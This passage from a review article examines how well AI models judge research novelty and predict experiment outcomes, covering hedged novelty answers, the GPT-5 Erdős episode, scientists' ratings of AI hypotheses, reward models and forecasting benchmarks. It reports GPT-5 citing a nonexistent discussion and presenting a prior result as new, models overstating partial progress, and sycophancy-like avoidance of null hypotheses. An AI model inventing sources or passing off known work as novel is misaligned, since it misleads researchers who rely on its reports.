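| Studied, with the answering paper | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Studied, answering paper missing | 45% | 12% | 42% | 68% | 3.42 |
| Open, with the source paper | 0% | 70% | 30% | 5% | 2.55 |
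| Open, topical papers only | 0% | 18% | 82% | 5% | 3.27 |

The grades depended on the papers in the list. Studied questions got about 1 when the answering paper was there and 3.42 when it was missing, slightly above the average for open questions with a similar list. The model could also draw on memory when it estimated the probability that a question had been studied. Astra correctly identified 92% of the studied questions when it could recall the missing paper, but only 21% when it could not. So the AUC of 0.52 shows only that novelty grades are uninformative about earlier study when the search has missed the answering paper. A user cannot tell from the grade that this has happened.

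An AUC of 0.84 shows good discrimination but doesn't establish calibration. With the shared list of papers, Opus gave the 40 COLM questions an average probability of 34% of having already been studied, while Sol gave them 8%. Zyskind had selected questions that were open, so a low estimate like Sol's looks better here. To test calibration, someone would have to collect questions as researchers actually ask them and compare the estimates with the share that had already been studied.

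### Building the answer from separate checks

Zyskind's repair uses judgements that the models already make. The system first asks for the separate yes-or-no judgement and has the model check the cited papers one by one. A fixed template then assembles the answer in this order:

1. The judgement on whether the question has been studied.
2. What the closest paper leaves unanswered, according to the model's own check.
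3. The other cited papers, as related work.

For Astra, this raised the share of COLM questions plainly called open from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same lists of papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to begin with their judgement raised it only to 63%. The opening sentence usually agreed with the separate judgement, but the description of earlier work after it still made the question sound partly answered.

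The template cannot correct a wrong judgement. With the shared lists, Fable wrongly judged that 18% of the questions had already been studied, and its repaired answers repeated the mistake. The checks also need the full text of the closest papers. On a mixed set of studied and open questions, the repaired answer kept the paper that answered a studied question 73% of the time when Astra checked only abstracts, and every time when it checked full texts.

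The wording of the request matters almost as much as the template. Zyskind tried five phrasings with Astra and Sonnet, and the direct question "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. Asking which published studies had addressed the question and what they had found worked much better. On 30 open questions, it raised Astra's share of plain answers from 3% to 80%, compared with 83% for the template. A researcher can ask for the studies first, then give those papers to the assistant in a new session and ask for a yes or no and a probability.

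It is less clear how much harm the hedging does. Zyskind had other models read the answers and decide whether to pursue the project. When an answer did not plainly call the question open, the models recommended explaining what the project added to earlier work 84% of the time, compared with 23% when it did. But they recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. Explaining a project's contribution is also reasonable advice for most researchers.

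The repair changed these recommendations less than it changed the answers. When Sonnet and Luna were the readers, the share of recommendations to explain the contribution fell only from 52% to 49%, because it rose for answers that had been clear before the repair. When Opus and Astra were the readers, that share fell from 70% to 39%. The experiment included no human readers, and a person deciding how to spend a year may react to the hedge more strongly than any of these models, or may ignore it. Most of the questions were about machine learning, where papers often combine familiar methods in new settings. The models might hedge less in a field with fewer close variants.

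### How GPT-5 came to have "solved" ten Erdős problems

The opposite error is to treat an answered question as open. The best-known case, from October 2025, began with a correct answer from a model. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying ChatGPT for checking the literature, gave it a problem from Thomas Bloom's list, and got back a reference. The problem, number 339, is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct members of a set. Erdős had raised it in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, so checking every later paper by hand would have taken a very long time.

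Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then ran the same search on every problem listed as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that they gave the model a link or screenshot and told it to look for a solution despite the "open" label. It found published solutions to ten problems. One of them, problem 1043, had been solved in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the standard review of that paper didn't mention it. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, but GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress, an error similar to the near-match claims in Zyskind's study.

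The announcements became less accurate as they spread. On 11 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved a problem by realising that "it had actually been solved 20 years ago". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke later wrote that the model had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that the problems had been open for decades.

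Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the announcement embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised.

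Bubeck had also posted that GPT-5 had found solutions. He deleted the post the next day, saying people had misunderstood him. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus quotes a longer explanation in which Bubeck said the posts had caused "unnecessary confusion" and his remark of 11 October was a joke. Marcus did not believe it was a misunderstanding. The Decoder makes the narrower point that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still chose the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either discovering an answer or looking one up.

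So the episode provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 overestimates novelty, because the model had correctly identified the problems as solved. The people who announced the result left out where the solutions came from.

Another case in the same collection does show a model presenting old work as new. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many constraints a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. It first kept giving a wrong answer and cited an online discussion that had never taken place. It then produced an elegant proof that the number is at least half the size of the underlying graph, rounded down. The researchers found a construction that matched this bound and thought they had settled a question that had interested them for years. But Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof was identical to his.

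After learning of Alon's paper, the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new session. It gave the right answer and named the paper. This check takes minutes, but nobody had thought to run it before celebrating. A single query can't show how reliable the check is.

### Checking later results for earlier solutions

Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting failed literature searches on the problems' pages after October. Sawhney and Sellke call such a search a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. The value of this certificate depends on how likely a published solution was before the search. Suppose a model finds a published solution 80% of the time when one exists, and 5% of a group of problems have one. A failed search then lowers the chance that a problem in the group has a published solution from 5% to about 1%.

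The chance that a solution already exists is higher for problems that an AI system has just solved, because an easy solution is more likely to have occurred to someone already. Aletheia derived eight of its 13 meaningful answers to Erdős problems itself, and Feng and colleagues later found published solutions for three of those eight. If the starting chance is three in eight, the same failed search lowers it to about 11%. The team read Aletheia's reasoning logs to confirm that it had not copied the three solutions directly, but Aletheia may still have absorbed them in training.

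On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős himself had settled it. Barreto said that he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. Aletheia had already found that the problem was solved, but Feng and colleagues had not yet published their results.

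Problem 728, which Barreto and Price solved in January 2026, had no known earlier solution, only similar results with similar proofs. Tao called it a milestone, noting that in most previous cases somebody had later found a solution in the literature. The public register that *From Solvers to Research* summarises gives a rough idea of how often this still happened. By 30 June 2026 it had about 60 entries in which an AI system worked largely alone and nobody had found comparable literature, in addition to the two dozen or so for which somebody had found it afterwards. So nearly 30% of these apparently new results had a comparable predecessor, and the share can only rise as people keep searching.

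Novelty is easier to check for a famous problem, because many specialists would know if someone had solved it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published the result with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed the proof and its importance.

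But a new result can still contain old ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, on problems where it said there had been "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results relied on recent work by other people. One improved the best known limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. The mathematician Stephen Miller said that its central argument came from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and accused OpenAI of plagiarism. The other, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

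OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and changed the announcement. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each result as resolving or making substantial progress on "a long-standing open problem". This claim is safer because a problem can stay open for decades while other people work out most of what is needed to solve it.

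Bloom has since helped choose 68 open problems for a benchmark described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The benchmark aims to avoid the obscure problems behind many early AI successes. Epoch AI (2026), which runs it, reports that 17 of the 68 have been solved since August. As of 29 October, the training data of every model Epoch AI had tested ended before the first of these solutions appeared, so none could have memorised one. An older, unnoticed solution could still exist, although this is less likely for problems that Bloom considers difficult and interesting. *FrontierMath Erdős* also notes that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

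## Scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses and a model trained on them

Reviewers of machine learning papers supplied most of the novelty grades in the tests above. Bao and colleagues asked researchers in other sciences to rate ideas that language models had proposed about the researchers' own papers. The team compared these ratings with those of LLM judges, then trained its own judge on the researchers' ratings.

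### How the survey worked

The team collected 121,640 preprints from 2023 onwards, 68% of them in biology and 20% in medicine, with the rest in chemistry and the social sciences. It left out arXiv, the main server for computing and mathematics, because language models have usually been trained on its papers and few of those papers test hypotheses. For each preprint, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses and summarized the background and the problem they wanted to solve. The team discarded any summary containing a sentence too similar to the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the summaries alone.

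Of the 112,101 authors invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part. Each participant received five AI hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also said how willing they would be to pursue each one. The 25,139 usable sets of ratings came from 5,259 participants. Respondents and non-respondents had similar ages, publication records and citation counts, but they may have differed in their attitudes to AI.

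Authors are unusually well-informed judges, since they know the literature and have often already run an experiment on the same puzzle. But they were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and they preferred safe ideas to surprising ones. An extra point of probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for an extra point of novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. Willingness to pursue an idea is therefore a poor standard for checking verdicts on its quality, and the other three ratings are better.

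### Three LLM judges from 2025

Bao and colleagues gave the same definitions and scales to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering. All three models date from 2025 and have since been superseded. No model's ratings of any quality had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Like the novelty graders, the models gave mostly ratings in the upper middle of the scale, so they passed weak ideas that the scientists had marked down heavily. The team then told the models to give a 1 to clearly poor ideas and a 9 to clearly excellent ones, but this increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

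The judges looked even worse when the team compared their separate ratings of two hypotheses to predict which one a scientist would call more novel. Gemini was right on 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. The judges often gave both hypotheses the same rating, and a tie could not match the scientist's choice, so the low score doesn't mean that Gemini preferred the less novel idea. For example, if it gave tied ratings on 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be right on 30%.

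The survey told scientists that the hypotheses came from AI and that some might be intentionally weak, while the judges' prompt mentioned neither. That warning may explain some of the scientists' harshness.

### Tests of newer judges

Current models seem to agree with experts more closely. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from six AI systems without knowing which system had produced each. Averaged over six qualities, the correlation between experts was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with them was 0.59. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Everyone agreed least on soundness, the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

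Astra's correlation of 0.59 isn't directly comparable with the survey's 0.35. Ideas from six systems in 12 fields probably vary more in quality than five hypotheses about one puzzle, which makes them easier to rank. With only 72 ideas, Astra's true correlation could plausibly be anything from about 0.4 to 0.7.

High agreement between models is much easier to find, but it is weaker evidence. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), three LLM judges almost always picked the same hypothesis from a pair. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges ranked 1,602 attempts by AI agents at real scientific requests in nearly the same order, but their scores differed by an average of 1.0 point overall and 1.47 points on scientific accuracy. Judges that agree on the order can also share an error. Bao and colleagues had four language models measure how surprising each hypothesis was, given its background. The models' results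 correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94, but their average was almost unrelated to the scientists' novelty ratings.

### Higher novelty scores for AI hypotheses

For 5,000 of the puzzles, Bao and colleagues also had two judges rate the authors' own hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average novelty ratings were 6.67 for the AI hypotheses and 4.36 for the authors'. DeepSeek R1's were 7.30 and 6.20. The authors' hypotheses scored slightly higher on feasibility and probability, but the differences were not statistically significant.

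The survey can't show that the higher novelty scores were wrong, because no scientists rated the authors' hypotheses for comparison. Two things other than error by the judges could also explain the scores. The judges rated how far a hypothesis went beyond the background they were given, which came from the introduction to the authors' paper and presumably led up to the authors' hypothesis. The AI models had also been told to "be creative" and propose untested ideas.

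The professor's check in Sternlicht and colleagues' study showed that such preferences can be mistaken, but the judges there did not always prefer the AI-written idea. They often failed to choose, and in some set-ups Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on more than half of the pairs. The judges also did slightly worse when the ideas were presented as research plans instead of abstracts, mostly on pairs that included an AI-written idea.

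Extra detail may be part of the reason. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) used a creativity test in which people and models think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Three automatic graders, including one based on GPT-4o, scored the models' answers higher. After the researchers controlled for how elaborate the answers were, the human answers scored higher. These answers are much simpler than a hypothesis in biology, so the result may not apply there. Users can still guard against the effect by cutting competing ideas to the same length and level of detail.

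LLM judges do rate some human ideas above AI ones. *AgentIdeaBench* rewrote landmark papers in the same format as its AI hypotheses, and the judges scored the papers 1.00 to 2.24 points above the AI average in each of five disciplines. But landmark papers contain some of the best ideas people have had, and the judges may have recognised them, so the result is little evidence of how a judge would rate an ordinary researcher's unpublished idea.

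### Few hypotheses that predict no effect

Bao and colleagues argue that AI "rarely says no" in another sense, because models seldom propose that an expected effect is absent. They call such a proposal a substantive null hypothesis, as distinct from the formal null hypothesis in a statistical test, which researchers usually hope to reject. In one example, the question was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over about six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The original researchers predicted that changing the mix would have no effect, reasoning that hostility between parties comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan the user was.

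Authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so even less often. In a second sample of 10,000 journal articles from 2026, the authors' rate was 1.0%. The highest rate for any model was 0.35%, GPT-4o's was 0.02%, and o1 proposed none. When a preprint's authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model proposed one in 90.6% of cases.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. Their prompt asked for "publishable" hypotheses, and journals favour positive results. The human researchers may also have had preliminary data suggesting an effect was absent, or may have rewritten their hypotheses after seeing the results. However, giving the models the paper's introduction did not consistently change how often they proposed null hypotheses.

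Bao and colleagues describe the shortage of null hypotheses as a kind of sycophancy, but their test of the cause gave mixed results. They compared three models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit its users. After this training, Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer null hypotheses and Ministral-3B 91% fewer, while OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Another likely cause is the scientific literature that models learn from, which contains fewer null results than positive ones.

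The team also found that the share of medical and social science abstracts without any null statement had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose afterwards. This trend can't show that AI was responsible. When the team had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the rate of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

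A model that rarely proposes null hypotheses might still judge them fairly, but the survey did not test this. A researcher could test it by collecting experiments with known results, some positive and some null, and comparing each result with the model's stated probability that the effect exists.

### The Bradley–Terry reward model

Since general-purpose judges did poorly, Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. They turned the five ratings from each scientist into pairs, left out ties, and trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to give the preferred hypothesis in each pair a higher score. They used only four pairs per scientist, because adding pairs whose order could be inferred from the others led the model to memorise its training data.

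The method rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the chance that a scientist prefers one hypothesis to the other. If hypothesis A has score a and hypothesis B has score b, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the chance that the scientist prefers A is 69%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty called the loss. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the scientist's actual choice, so it is 0.37 if the scientist preferred A and 1.17 if the scientist preferred B.

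In this basic form, a scientist who rates two hypotheses 8 and 7 has the same influence as one who rates them 8 and 2. To use the strength of the preference, the team added a margin:

loss = ln(1 + e^(λm − d))

Here d is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. Suppose the scientist rated A 8 and B 5, so that m is 3, and the model scores A 0.8 higher than B. The loss is 0.37 when λ is 0, 0.47 when λ is 0.1, and 2.31 when λ is 1. A larger λ therefore pushes the model to move the two scores further apart. The best value was 1 for biology and social science but 0 for medicine, where the margin did not help.

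The team trained one general model on all the ratings and a separate model for each field. The table shows how often each agreed with scientists whose ratings were not used in training. The first number in each cell is for the general model and the second is for the field's own model.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63% / 69% | 57% / 62% | 64% / 67% |
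| Medicine | 62% / 67% | 66% / 60% | 68% / 66% |
| Social science | 63% / 64% | 62% / 62% | 64% / 67% |
| Chemistry | 63% / 60% | 59% / 48% | 68% / 62% |

Field-specific models did better where the team had many ratings, as in biology. Chemistry had the fewest ratings, and its model did worse than the general one on all three qualities. Three leading reward models trained on people's general preferences scored between 47% and 55%, close to guessing. Learning which chatbot answers people like therefore did not teach these models which hypotheses scientists find novel.

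The reward model's advantage over LLM judges is smaller when the judges can compare two hypotheses directly. With direct comparison, o4-mini Deep Research was right on 61% of novelty pairs, one or two points below the general reward model, and on 59% of feasibility pairs, above the reward model's 57% in biology. But the judges' choices changed when the team swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse rather than better. The reward model scores each hypothesis separately, so order can't affect its scores.

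The reward model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, which the judges lacked in these direct comparisons. Scientists tended to rate ideas resembling their own as more probable and less novel, so the model could have learned to score ideas by that resemblance instead of assessing them. The team could measure how much this contributed by checking how often resemblance alone picks the right hypothesis.

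### The 61% agreement between reviewers

Bao and colleagues report that their reward models exceed the 61% agreement between human reviewers. This is true of most results in the table, but not of the general model's results on feasibility in biology and chemistry.

The 61% comes from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, mostly in computing. The team took pairs of papers from the same conference and checked whether the first-listed and second-listed reviewers' scores put them in the same order, then repeated this for other positions in the list. The two papers usually had different first reviewers, so a harsh reviewer could make the better paper look worse. In the survey, one scientist rated both hypotheses, which removes this source of noise. The hypotheses were also chosen to be distinct, which may have made them easier to rank.

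Even with matching data, 61% would not be the most a model could achieve. If scores follow bell curves, the rate of agreement depends on the correlation r between two reviewers of the same paper:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Agreement of 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. A judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of many reviewers would correlate at about 0.58 (√0.34) with any one of them and agree with that reviewer on about 70% of pairs. So a model can exceed 61% just by learning the reviewers' average opinion.

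By the same calculation, the LLM judges' highest correlation of 0.35 is about what one conference reviewer achieves in predicting another, which makes it look less poor. We can't tell whether a second biologist would have done better, because only one author rated each hypothesis in the survey.

Agreement rates also vary with the pairs people judge. In *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026), graduate students agreed with a panel of LLM judges on 80% of comparisons between research ideas. To benchmark the reward model fairly, a second scientist from the same field would have to read the first scientist's paper and then rate the same five hypotheses.

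### Whose taste the model learns

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model learns current taste, which changes as a field develops. If biologists today underrate a type of idea, a model trained on their ratings will underrate it too. A research group that used the model to choose its projects could miss the same opportunities as everyone else. Even the model's "probability" score predicts only which hypothesis a scientist finds more believable, and nobody in the study tested whether the hypotheses were true.

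The scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, which is less of a problem for the reward model than for the survey's average ratings. The model learns only from the differences between a scientist's ratings, and those stay the same if someone who dislikes AI takes two points off every hypothesis. Knowing the source could still affect the ranking if scientists credited AI with sensible ideas but dismissed its strange ones as mistakes.

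Taste also differs between individuals. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each rater, including two doctoral researchers, who each rated 2,000 ideas, and three language models. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences 9 percentage points better than one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings. Replacing scientists with an LLM judge to save money would therefore teach a reward model that particular judge's preferences.

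Another way to save money is to build the comparisons automatically. *IdeaReward* (2026) used the Bradley–Terry method to train two small models on 19,670 pairs of ideas built this way, many of them derived from published papers. Automatic pairing supplies far more data than most surveys could, but the models can learn only the distinction the procedure used to decide which idea in each pair was better.

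### Accuracy on pairs and calibration

Accuracy on pairs measures discrimination, much like an AUC calculated within each scientist's set of ideas. Adding 10 to every score would change neither the order nor the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's score as an absolute measurement and recommends testing calibration as well as accuracy on pairs.

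*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas by comparing each new idea with all the others in its group and basing the idea's reward on the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of five, an idea that beats the other four gets the full reward of 1, whether the five are all excellent or all hopeless. The reward therefore doesn't measure how good an idea is in absolute terms, which is acceptable when the aim is to choose among ideas.

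The Bradley–Terry formula produces probabilities, so Bao and colleagues could have checked whether scientists chose A in about 70% of the pairs where the formula gives A a 70% chance, but they report only accuracy. The margin also makes good calibration unlikely. Suppose 69% of scientists prefer A to B, and every scientist rates the two hypotheses three points apart. Without the margin, the loss is lowest when the formula gives A a 69% chance. With the margin, at λ = 1, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 3.2 higher than B's, which the formula converts to a 96% chance. A still ranks above B, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but anyone who takes the 96% literally will be badly overconfident.

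Refitting the probabilities on new pairs could correct this, but they would still measure the chance that a scientist prefers one hypothesis to another. To estimate the chance that a hypothesis is true, the team would need experimental results. Those results could also be used to score forecasts the survey has already collected, because its instructions define a probability rating of 5 as an even chance of being true. If 1 stands for 0% and 9 for 100%, each rating can be converted to a probability, then given a Brier score once somebody has run the experiment.

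## Predicting which ideas will work when tested

The surest way to learn whether an idea works is to carry it out. A group at Stanford University arranged for 43 research ideas to be carried out after experts had judged them as written proposals.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) first paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to propose new ways of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the agent's were right only half the time.

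A panel of 79 researchers then scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. The panel included 24 of the experts who had proposed ideas, but none reviewed their own. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas averaged 4.84. The experts may not have offered their best work. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it around the top 43% of their past ideas.

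The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The team split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with this sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of NeurIPS 2021 papers agreed 66.0% of the time. The best of five LLM judges matched the reviewers on 53.3% of the ideas. The same judge had picked the accepted paper from 71.4% of pairs of ICLR submissions rewritten as proposals, so its success did not carry over to untested ideas. It may also have seen some of the ICLR papers in training.

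### Scores before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each chose some topics and received a random idea from them. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and the code. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether a person or the AI had written each idea.

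| Average score | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, while the 19 experts' ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and almost nothing on the other three. This difference in the drops is statistically significant. The AI ideas ended up below the experts' ideas on all four measures, but with so few projects those gaps could be due to chance.

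Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers who had the results could see whether the ideas worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned. Some AI proposals were not feasible as written. One relied on a dataset that does not exist, and six called for studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six did not change the result.

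Luck probably explains a small part of the fall in effectiveness scores. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas as a whole had averaged about 5.5. If the first reviewers happened to be generous to those 24, new reviewers would have scored them lower even without any experiments. This could account for perhaps half a point of the 1.9-point fall. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change what other people have published. The second group of reviewers may have found closer earlier work because they had a full paper to read, or disappointing results may have made the ideas seem more ordinary.

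In this study, the better-rated proposals did not reliably become the better projects. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the experiments was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for them could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. All the ideas also concerned prompting, so they may have been too alike to rank easily. But the result weakens expert opinion as a standard for checking models, because a model that reproduced the first reviewers' scores perfectly would have been almost no help in choosing which of these projects to run.

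### Choosing the better of two ideas

A model can learn directly from the outcomes of published experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules. They counted the method that did better on most of the benchmarks as the winner. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 new pairs. It chose the winner 77% of the time.

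To prevent leaked answers, the team included in every test pair at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. People checked that the extracted descriptions and results matched the original papers. The model had to choose the same idea in both orders, or its answer counted as wrong. To look for shortcuts, the team added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and also tested 289 features the model might have relied on, such as complicated mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when such a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser, so the model may rely on some of these features, but they don't explain most of its accuracy.

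Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, about twice what a judge would score by flipping a coin for each order, so Wen and colleagues are too harsh in describing it as near chance. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the winner in both orders, which coin flips would do 25% of the time. If GPT-4.1 chose the same idea in both orders on 70% of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 74% of those.

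On 45 pairs of NLP ideas, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). The experts answered each question once, so guessing would have given them 50%. Counting only the expert who did best on each topic raises the experts' score to 27 pairs, but the team could identify those experts only in hindsight.

The team also tested the system on 33 unpublished pairs from the Stanford project, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. The system was right on 21 (63.6%). This is the cleanest test because no model could have seen the results in training, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

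Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached the same 77% with a far smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which can run on one good graphics card. GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the same test. Their safeguards were weaker, because the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, and Qwen3-8B's original training data could have covered both. On 705 pairs from outside NLP, with results published in 2024 or later, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both scores are well above 25%, but most of the small model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared.

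Mule and colleagues also tested their models on a version of the earlier team's test set. Their best model scored 67.5%, which they compare with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which had scored 77%.

Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave models the first fifth of each of two training runs and a description of how the runs differed, then asked which would end with the lower error. On pairs that differed in something other than the learning rate, Claude Opus 5 averaged 94% correct when it compared the runs directly and 62% when the runs were ranked by its separate forecasts for each. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 72% and 54%.

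### Predicting how much an idea will help

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict what a single idea will achieve. It used 269 changes to programs for eight old machine learning competitions. Five current models each received the program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

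Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the real results, compared with 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus ranks highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. The direction may be harder to predict in practice, because the team had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get a spread of outcomes, and a research agent rarely proposes such changes.

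A good forecaster's predictions are less extreme than the results, because the largest gains usually include some luck that the forecaster can't foresee. Opus's predictions fit this pattern, rising by only 0.61 for each unit of real change. Bansal and colleagues instead take the pattern as evidence that every model underestimates large changes. A user needs to know how much of a predicted gain to expect, which is R² divided by the slope. For Opus, this is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. By this measure, the models were overconfident. When Opus predicted a gain of 10, the average result was about 8, and for Kimi K3 it was about 6.

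Outside computing, the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%.

The experts were still far more useful than that tie suggests, because they could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. Experts and models both rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable, so a laboratory could skip some experiments on their advice. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how they rated predictability or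 their own confidence. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and nobody has reported whether they can tell which of their predictions are likely to be right.

### Choosing experiments

A research agent can make good choices without stating any probability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight unpublished machine learning problems, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so that the tested model's programming ability would not affect its score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

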